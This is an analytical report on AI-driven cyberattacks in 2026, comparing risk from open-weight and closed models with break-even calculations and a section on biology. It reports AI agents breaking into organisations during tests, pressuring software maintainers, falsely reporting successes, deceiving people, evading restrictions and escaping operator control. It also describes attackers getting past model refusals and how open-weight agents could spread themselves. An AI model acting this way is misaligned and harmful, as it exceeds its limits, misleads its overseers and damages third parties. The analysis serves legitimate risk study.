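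The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In another incident, Mythos 5 tried to upload malicious code to a real software repository and pressure the maintainers into accepting it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*.

The models in these cases did harm while evaluators were testing them, and OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its models' safeguards. These cases are therefore not evidence that unevaluated agents are dangerous, but they do show that an agent can do real damage without a criminal directing it.

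### Open-weight models

Many of the attacks in autumn 2026 used ARTEX, a free program for testing network security that a Chinese engineer published in July. ARTEX is a scaffold, so its operator has to connect it to a model, which can be open or closed. One agent plans the break-in, and others carry out the steps and record their findings in a shared store. The engineer withdrew the code in October because of the abuse, but copies still circulate.

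Attackers who use ARTEX most often choose DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models, according to an FBI alert quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when an operator describes the job as a security test. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack if the request stated no criminal purpose. Tests of the model alone don't cover what ARTEX adds, so the combination is an unevaluated agent, but its operator apparently doesn't need to remove the model's safeguards first.

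Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked group, ran the largest campaign that investigators have tied mainly to an open-weight model. It attacked foreign ministries, defence and semiconductor companies and telecom providers in at least 14 countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations' networks. CrowdStrike's higher figure of about 140 break-ins, in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets* (2026), includes cases in which it has only moderate confidence. The group's agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person typing.

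But the open model didn't work alone. A person gave it instructions in Chinese at key points, and a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify, did part of the work. At a Greek government body, the operator supplied keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, and the agent used them to read people's email. A competent hacker with those keys could have done the same, so the model mostly added speed there.

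The campaign against online shops shows how cheap such attacks have become. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a hacker's agents try to break into more than 1,200 sites, as Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* describes. The hacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. According to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), an average job cost about $5, and about 10 percent of attacks succeeded in the groups Fagerland studied. The cost of each success was therefore roughly

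$5 ÷ 0.10 = $50.

This is a real instance of an attacker making up for a low success rate with many cheap attempts.

It isn't certain which model the hacker used. One component of the hacker's system had a name that combined Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Code can run other companies' models, as it did in Semgrep's tests, so its presence doesn't prove that the hacker used a Claude model. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the combination is very difficult to determine. The same uncertainty applies to the attacks in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, where Deepwatch reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro did the reasoning and Claude Code ran the commands.

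The number of break-ins is also uncertain. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses confirmed incidents, but most of the other victims didn't answer Reuters. Agents' own records aren't fully reliable either. Check Point found that agents running on ARTEX sometimes report successes that never happened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026).

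Earlier in the year, an agent running on DeepSeek had failed completely. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that the agent found 84 servers running a program with a known flaw. Only one looked vulnerable, and the attack on it failed because the server lacked a necessary setting. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times. This single case doesn't show that open models became much better attackers between the summer and October, especially since the later attackers used different scaffolds and targets.

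Two experts saw different levels of skill in two autumn campaigns. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said the online-shop attacks were beyond a novice running other people's tools. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group thought Vapor Panda's campaign looked like the work of such novices, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, and saw no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. A person chose the goal in both campaigns, but the online-shop hacker left the agents alone for most of the work, while Vapor Panda's operator kept intervening.

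### What criminal tools are built on

Sellers on crime forums advertise chatbots for hackers, similar to the earlier WormGPT, as custom models without restrictions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that at least one of them, Xanthorox, ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Its seller had promised a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing emails. Google closed the accounts involved. Google concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones instead. A tool that nobody has tested may therefore contain a model that evaluators have studied closely.

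A service like this needs access to someone else's model, and criminals often steal that access. InfoCom reports that one group collected nearly 3,000 access keys and account details for AI services from more than 1,700 systems in seven weeks. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon found ARTEX agents that searched for such keys, checked that they worked and used them to pay for more searching.

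Criminals who use open-weight models need neither the sellers nor stolen keys. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals. Some got the model itself to explain how. These discussions show that people were interested, but not that they did any harm, and one of the security consultants Axios interviewed said that many of the AI-written attacks he had seen weren't very good.

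Cisco Talos describes a Spanish-speaking hacker who did switch models while trying to find flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the first model refused, the hacker moved to an "uncensored" one, which did the work quickly. The resulting agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. Talos doesn't name the second model. It may well have been an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, in which case this would be a clear example of an untested model enabling harm that a tested model's refusals had delayed.

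### "Black October"

In October 2026, serious security problems came to light so quickly that some specialists called the month "Black October". The most alarming were two flaws in PHP, the language that runs around 70 percent of websites. Sundararajan's *Black October* credits their discovery to two security teams using closed models, one with OpenAI's frontier models and the other with Google's in-house ones.

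Both teams reported the flaws so that volunteers could fix them, but details leaked before the fix was ready. Zvi's *The Hackening* (2026) reports that Amazon saw attacks on 17 October, four days before the announcement. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, later counted millions of attempts. Nobody has publicly identified a model behind those attacks, and some attackers may have worked from the leaked details without one.

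The same month, an attack on the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets led to similar speculation. Researchers showed that AI could help build a working attack on those systems in 28 minutes for about $6, but nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI.

Investigators know more about the tools used in the ConnectWise case, but not about the model. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked the attack to a Chinese-aligned group that used ARTEX, which Microsoft said can work with any model. Microsoft wrote that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts, while the FBI says the attack gave access to that many. The thefts from US intelligence agencies apparently also involved ARTEX, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*.

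ARTEX is popular with DeepSeek users, so an open-weight model is a reasonable guess in these cases. But the South Korean attacker used ARTEX alongside Claude, so the use of ARTEX alone doesn't establish that the model was open-weight.

### How cases come to light

Developers of closed models can report the misuse they see on their own systems, but nobody can do that for a privately run model. Misuse of closed models is therefore more likely to be documented, even if open-weight models are misused just as often.

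Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with closed models in a year, and the developers discover and publish 20 percent of them. The record then contains 200 such cases. It also contains 20 attacks with privately run open models. The true number of open-model attacks is

true attacks = recorded cases ÷ share that comes to light,

so it depends on a share that nobody knows.

| Share of open-model attacks that comes to light | True number of open-model attacks | Open models' share of all attacks |
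|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 9% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 80% |

All three rows fit the same record of 200 cases involving closed models and 20 involving open ones. Open models could therefore have been behind 80 percent of attacks, even though they account for only 9 percent of the recorded cases.

Investigators found several of the real open-model cases only because the attackers were careless. In the August case, the hacker's agent accidentally exposed its own file server to the internet. Fagerland found the online-shop campaign by scanning for control panels that hackers had left open. Amazon learned of the stolen keys when ARTEX agents contacted decoy servers and sent records of their work. The known cases therefore probably leave out attackers who make fewer mistakes.

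Scans for ARTEX also suggest that the published campaigns are a small part of its use. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted it, 1,608 of which were live and open to the public. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found 1,465 hosts, but about 650 were in two blocks with identical settings. These counts don't measure the number of attacks, because some operators may be doing authorised security tests and one attacker can run several copies.

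The bias can favour either open or closed models. Cisco Talos relied on logs left behind by people's AI tools, mostly from closed services, so its sample probably overstates the share of closed models. Fagerland's method could overstate the share of open ones, because it finds people who run a free attack tool and forget to secure it. Many users of open-weight models also rent them from hosting companies, which could report misuse. Developers of closed models choose what to publish, so a company that reports every case will look worse than one that doesn't.

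The rise in recorded attacks is also hard to interpret. CrowdStrike saw roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in most of October. Attacks probably increased, since ARTEX was new and spreading, but the count may also have risen because investigators were learning to recognise its traces.

Victims would notice a large disaster whichever model caused it, so the absence of such a disaster is better evidence than the count of smaller cases. This absence gives some support to the claim that unevaluated agents have so far been a limited risk, and to Lambert's view in October that harm was growing without a sudden jump. It can't show that open models caused only a small part of the harm that did occur, because several of the largest attacks have no identified model.

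The critics can cite Vapor Panda and the online shops as evidence that models well behind the frontier already help people break into real organisations, but those cases don't show how much harm the models added. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's statement that ARTEX uses existing techniques and tools. Some of the attackers would therefore probably have broken into some of the same networks without it, but more slowly.

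The record is weakest on agents that cause harm without being told to. All the well-documented cases come from closed developers' own tests, in which researchers could trace what the agents had done. If a private agent broke into a company against its owner's wishes, the company would see an ordinary hack, and the owner would have good reason to say nothing. The Center for AI Safety mentions researchers who said they had encountered a fleet of rogue Chinese agents online and noticed them only because of unusual activity during a programming contest. The lack of confirmed cases involving privately run agents is therefore very weak evidence that they behave better than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic were testing.

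## At what capability level unevaluated agents become the main source of risk

We can't tell from incident records which models cause more harm, because investigators often don't know which one an attacker used. But we can work out the conditions under which open-weight models would cause more harm than closed ones. These depend on how often each kind of model succeeds at an attack, how often people attempt one with it, and how many attempts the closed developers' safeguards stop.

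### A break-even calculation

The calculation below is an illustration, with no claim to forecast real attacks. It covers one harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network, and uses these quantities:

- p_f and p_o are the success rates of the best closed model and the best open one.
- n_f and n_o are the numbers of times people try the task with each.
- b is the share of closed-model attempts that safeguards block.

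Open models cause more successful attacks when

n_o × p_o > n_f × (1 − b) × p_f.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks with a closed model and 1,000 with an open one. Safeguards block 90 percent of the attempts with the closed model, and half of the remaining 100 succeed, so 50 attacks succeed in total. More attacks succeed with the open model if its success rate is above 5 percent.

CAISI's scores from May 2026 imply that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If GPT-5.5 succeeds 90 percent of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. Dividing 9 by 14 gives DeepSeek odds of 0.64 to 1, a success rate of 39 percent. The table repeats this calculation for four tasks. Its last two columns assume 1,000 attempts with each model and safeguards that block 90 percent.

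| Frontier success | Open success | Open models cause more attacks once safeguards block more than | Successful closed-model attacks | Successful open-model attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 92% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 7% | 87% | 50 | 66 |
| 90% | 39% | 57% | 90 | 389 |
| 99% | 88% | 12% | 99 | 875 |

Open models first become the main source of harm on tasks that closed frontier models already do reliably. A closed model that succeeds 99 percent of the time can hardly improve, so an open model can catch up. On a task that has only just become possible, the closed model succeeds about 13 times as often as the open one, so it remains the main source of harm unless its safeguards are very good.

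We can also fix the strength of the safeguards and ask how capable the models have to be. CAISI's scores imply that closed models gained 460 points in about eight months, or 58 points a month. If open and closed models both keep improving at that rate, and people make equal numbers of attempts with each, open models take the lead at these levels:

| Share that safeguards block | Frontier success at that point | Open success at that point | Months since the frontier reached 10% |
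|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 46% | 14 |
| 80% | 70% | 14% | 9 |
| 90% | 31% | 3% | 4 |

If safeguards block more than about 93 percent, open models lead on every task they can do at all.

Open models can become the main source of risk without getting more dangerous. Suppose each model gets 1,000 attempts at the task that the frontier model completes half the time. If closed developers improve their safeguards from blocking 80 percent of attempts to blocking 95 percent, successful attacks using closed models fall from 100 to 25. Open models still account for 66, so they become the main source even though the total falls from 166 to 91.

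### How the number of attempts changes the result

Assuming equal numbers of misuse attempts on open and closed models is convenient, but nobody knows the real ratio. For three possible ratios, the table shows the share of attempts on the closed model that safeguards must block before open models become the larger source of risk.

| Frontier success | One open attempt per ten closed | Equal attempts | Ten open attempts per closed one |
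|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 22% |
| 50% | 99% | 87% | Nothing |
| 90% | 96% | 57% | Nothing |
| 99% | 91% | 12% | Nothing |

The ratio of open to closed attempts matters more than the length of the lag. At CAISI's rate of progress, halving the lag from eight months to four lowers the break-even point from 87 percent to 58 percent on the task that frontier models complete half the time. With ten times as many open attempts as closed ones, open models are the larger source of risk on that task even if the closed model has no safeguards.

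Price is one reason to expect more attempted attacks with open models. According to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, the testing company Vals AI ran models against two simulated corporate networks, and an attack cost $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with a DeepSeek model. The same money would therefore buy roughly 6 to 23 times as many attempts with the DeepSeek model. But a criminal also has to find victims and turn stolen data into money. If those steps cost much more than the model, cheap tokens will increase the number of attacks by far less than that.

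Blocked criminals can also switch models, like the hacker who moved to an "uncensored" model when the first one refused. If everyone whom safeguards block does the same, each blocked attempt becomes an open-model attempt. On the task that frontier models complete 90 percent of the time, open models then become the main source of risk once safeguards block 40 percent of attempts, compared with 57 percent if nobody switches. Switching also reduces the benefit of good safeguards, because some of the people they stop succeed with an open model.

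Concern about cheaper models extends beyond open weights. CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that researchers thought a "middle class" of smaller models might become the greater threat over the long term. The models it named included the open-weight GLM-5.2 and closed models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and xAI's Grok 4.5.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation applies one gap in ability to every task. CAISI itself fits a separate scale for cyber ability. If the tasks that criminals attempt resemble a particular benchmark, we can instead put the average success rates on that benchmark directly into the formula. On CAISI's hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32 percent, which gives a break-even point of

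1 − 32 ÷ 71 ≈ 55 percent.

On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the scores were 96 and 90 percent, and the same formula gives 6 percent. Open models would therefore take the lead much earlier at answering scientific questions than at hacking.

Hacking skills don't all advance together either. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded in 100 percent of the short tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On avoiding detection, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent. Open developers could catch up with closed ones on avoiding detection because the best models have stopped improving at it, even while they fall further behind on exploiting flaws.

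If each attempt has a different victim, multiplying attempts by the success rate gives the expected number of successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if attackers keep trying to break into the same company, only their first success counts. Suppose each attacker tries ten times, and safeguards either ban the attacker at the start or never interfere. On the task that the frontier model completes half the time, independent attempts would raise its success rate to 99.9 percent and the open model's from 7 percent to about 50. Open models would then become the main source of risk once safeguards banned 50 percent of attackers. If every retry repeated the same mistake, the break-even point would stay at 87 percent.

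Counting attacks also ignores how much damage each one does. Suppose an easy attack costs its victim $10,000 and a hard one costs $10 million. The frontier succeeds at the easy attack 99 percent of the time and at the hard one 10 percent of the time, and safeguards block 90 percent. With 1,000 attempts at each attack per model, the results are:

| | Successful easy attacks | Successful hard attacks | Total damage |
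|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 99 | 10 | $101 million |
| Open model | 875 | 8 | $87 million |

Although open models cause eight times as many successful attacks here, closed models cause slightly more damage. These numbers illustrate the argument that the strongest systems are the larger danger. The argument depends on hard attacks being so much more harmful than easy ones that a small difference in how often hard attacks succeed outweighs hundreds of easy attacks.

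The formula also divides attacks by whether the model is open or closed, which doesn't quite match whether evaluators have tested the agent. CAISI tested the unmodified GLM-5.2, but probably not the scaffold a criminal would use with it. A criminal tool such as Xanthorox, which ran on commercial models, counts as closed even though nobody published a safety test of the tool.

### Where open models stand on hacking

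OpenAI sorts models' cyber abilities into levels that include High and Critical. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated a model's cyber abilities as High for the first time, as a precaution. By June 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the UK AI Security Institute found performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on short cyber tasks.

That doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would meet the full definition of High. OpenAI applied the level to GPT-5.3-Codex without being sure it qualified, and GLM-5.2 did worse on long attacks than on short tasks. High also covers a wide range of ability. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating months after GPT-5.3-Codex.

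The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 gives a better idea of long attacks. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights, and gave it initial access to the simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that stops at step 17 has therefore probably done less than half of the work.

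K3 fully succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. At those rates, open models would have the higher success rate on this task once safeguards blocked more than 83 to 86 percent of attempts with the closed models. That estimate is very uncertain because one success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The share that safeguards would need to block could therefore be anywhere from about 30 percent to more than 99 percent.

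The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it access and told it to. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability relies entirely on ExploitBench. The Decoder reports partial-credit scores on that test of 32.2 percent for K3, 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models.

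K3 did not gain full control on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. If its true success rate is zero, it contributes no full-control attacks, however many people use it and however good the safeguards on closed models are. If the rate is 7 percent, about the highest that fits the result, open models become the larger source of these attacks once the safeguards on closed models block 86 percent of attacks.

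GLM-5.3 changed this within weeks. In Anthropic's tests, which Kumari reports, it built complete ExploitBench attacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview. In a harder internal Anthropic test, where a model has to take control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. For the calculation, this counts as a task that open models have only just begun to do.

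The table puts several published results into the formula, assuming equal attempts with open and closed models.

| Test | Closed model | Open model | Open models lead once safeguards block more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step attack on a company network | 60% and 70% (best two models) | 10% (Kimi K3) | 83 to 86% |
| Full control of a browser engine | 49% (average of best models) | 0% (Kimi K3) | 86% or more |
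| Complete browser-engine attack, Anthropic's tests | 14% (Mythos Preview) | 12% (GLM-5.3) | 11% |
| CAISI's hacking challenges | 71% (GPT-5.5) | 39% (GLM-5.2) | 44% |
| Vals AI's two corporate networks | 81% (OpenAI's restricted cyber model) | 73% (DeepSeek) | 10% |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios | 90% (GPT-6 Astra) | 23% (GLM-5.3) | 74% |

The tests compared in the last row weren't identical, as The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes. The 23 percent figure is the share of scenarios GLM-5.3 completed at least once, not its success rate per attempt.

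In the Vals AI tests, one network was open to attack through a public website, and the other required the model to break into one company to reach another company's systems. The near-tie shows that open models can sometimes complete a long attack. But the models were following multi-step instructions, which may have spared them much of the planning that a less guided attack requires.

The choice of closed model explains much of the variation in the table. GLM-5.3's 12 percent is close to Mythos Preview's 14 percent, but OpenAI reports a perfect ExploitBench score for Astra. Against Astra, GLM-5.3's break-even point would be 88 percent. OpenAI was worried that the ExploitBench tasks might have been in Astra's training data, so it also built a version with 20 more recent flaws. On that version, Astra took full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

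OpenAI measured these abilities with the access it gives approved defenders, and the default version of Astra has stricter limits. Criminals who have neither that access nor Mythos Preview must choose between public closed models and open ones, so the gap they face may be smaller than the gap between the best models in the tests.

The risk also depends on how much misuse safeguards block, which varies with the user. They may block almost none by an expert with time to spare, and some less skilled hackers have got help just by claiming to have permission. For people who can't get past the safeguards, open models are probably already the main source of AI help with established attacks. Building an attack from a published fix seems to be one of these, since GLM-5.3 did it for six Firefox releases in tests reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026). Skilled attackers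 can probably still do more with a closed model.

### The Critical level and sudden jumps in ability

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in September 2026. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but couldn't break into fully hardened ones.

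In December, the UK AI Security Institute published a test on a harder network than "The Last Ones". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated research company with separate corporate, management and research systems, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted attack route. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to gain control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

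A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The conditions were easier than an attacker would face in a well-run company. Nobody was watching for intruders, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

This result is an exception to the rule that open models become the main source of risk on tasks that frontier models do reliably. If Astra succeeds 99 percent of the time, the calculation predicts an 88 percent success rate for an open model. But GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and GLM-5.3 had trailed Sol at building working attacks, so GLM-5.3 would very probably fail too. After a sudden jump in frontier capability, the gap on the new task can be far larger than the average gap between the models. How long frontier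 models have been reliable at a task is therefore a better guide to the risk from open models than how reliable frontier models are now.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach Astra's level of cyber ability during 2027. It based this on a lag of four to six months, according to Help Net Security. Astra was first released in September 2026, so that lag would put the date between January and March 2027. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for GLM-5.3, which would put it in March or April. Both estimates assume that a jump this large takes no longer to copy than ordinary progress.

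Until an open model can reliably attack well-protected networks, closed models are likely to remain the main source of AI-led attacks on them, if anyone carries out such attacks at all. After that, this could change quickly, because people blocked by Astra's safeguards could use the open model instead.

### Biology

Anthropic uses two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that can help more capable groups make new weapons that could do even greater damage. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that neither model had crossed CB-2. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so Mythos 5 may not be far below CB-2.

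Benchmark scores don't establish that open models have reached either level. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on GPQA Diamond, slightly below Mythos Preview's 93 percent, and answered sensitive biology questions more readily than the American models did. If written answers were all an attacker lacked, open models would already be the main source of risk in biology. But CAISI didn't check those answers for accuracy, and someone with correct instructions may still fail in the laboratory.

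*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people tasks that resembled the stages of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

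So few people finished that the trial can't rule out useful help from AI. It also used models from mid-2025, and by October 2026 no similar trial had tested newer ones. The trial therefore can't show whether current closed models have become much more helpful to novices, or whether current open models have followed them.

The trial does show that the break-even calculation needs a correction when people can succeed without AI. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed with only the internet, a model should get the blame only for successes beyond that rate. Suppose 10 percent succeed with a closed model and 8 percent with an open one. The raw success rates differ by a fifth, but the closed model adds 3.4 percentage points and the open one 1.4. With equal attempts, open models take the lead once safeguards block

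1 − 1.4 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 59 percent,

instead of the 20 percent that the raw rates suggest. The same correction applies to hacking, since competent hackers could often break in without a model.

Biological attacks are also much rarer than cyberattacks, so the main source of risk could still be small. Suppose ten people a year try to make a weapon with each kind of model, and none could succeed without AI. With the closed model, 1 percent of attempts would succeed if there were no safeguards, but safeguards block 99 percent of attempts. With the open model, about 0.07 percent would succeed, based on CAISI's figure for the capability gap. Closed models would then lead to one successful attack every 1,000 years on average, and open models to one every 140 years.

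Open models are the main source of risk here by a factor of seven. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on numbers that can't be derived from this calculation, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die. If a successful attack could kill millions, even one every 140 years would be far too many. If attempts using open models became ten times as likely to succeed, the expected wait for a successful attack would fall to about 14 years.

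### Agents that act without a human user

The calculation fits an agent that causes harm on its own much less well, because there is no criminal making attempts. The earlier formula for harmful acts is a better starting point, with running time in place of opportunities and an extra term for oversight:

harmful acts = hours that agents run × harmful attempts per hour × share that nobody stops × success rate.

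Even the success rate, the one part that capability tests measure, is harder to define than for misuse, because a criminal has a target, while an agent looking for an easier way to finish its work may attack whatever it can. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about how their test worked, and no test of their ability to attack a company chosen in advance would have covered this.

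Refusals and filters act on what a user asks for, so they may not prevent harm from an agent that was given a harmless task. In that case, protection depends on what the agent can access, who is watching it and whether someone can switch it off. A company testing a closed model may watch it closely and still fail to contain it, as OpenAI did, while someone running a private agent may give it full control of a computer and leave it unattended.

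An open-weight agent might become hard to stop at a lower capability level than a closed one because it can spread more easily. If it had a suitable computer, it could set up another copy of itself from a public download. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal the weights or keep using the developer's service, where the developer could cut it off.

Published evidence on open-weight agents covers how they tend to behave better than it covers the consequences. In September 2026, Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. The Straits Times reported no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, unlike the agents in the incidents at American companies. As in the incident record, that difference may reflect who was looking as much as how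 the agents behaved.

Nobody has published the other numbers in the formula: how many private agents are running, how many have access to passwords or payment systems, how often a stripped model attempts something harmful during ordinary work, and what share of those attempts the agents' owners notice. If our estimates of three of these numbers were each off by a factor of ten, the estimate of harmful acts could be off by a factor of 1,000. Comparing benchmark scores can't narrow that range enough to show whether open or closed agents are the larger danger when they act on their own.
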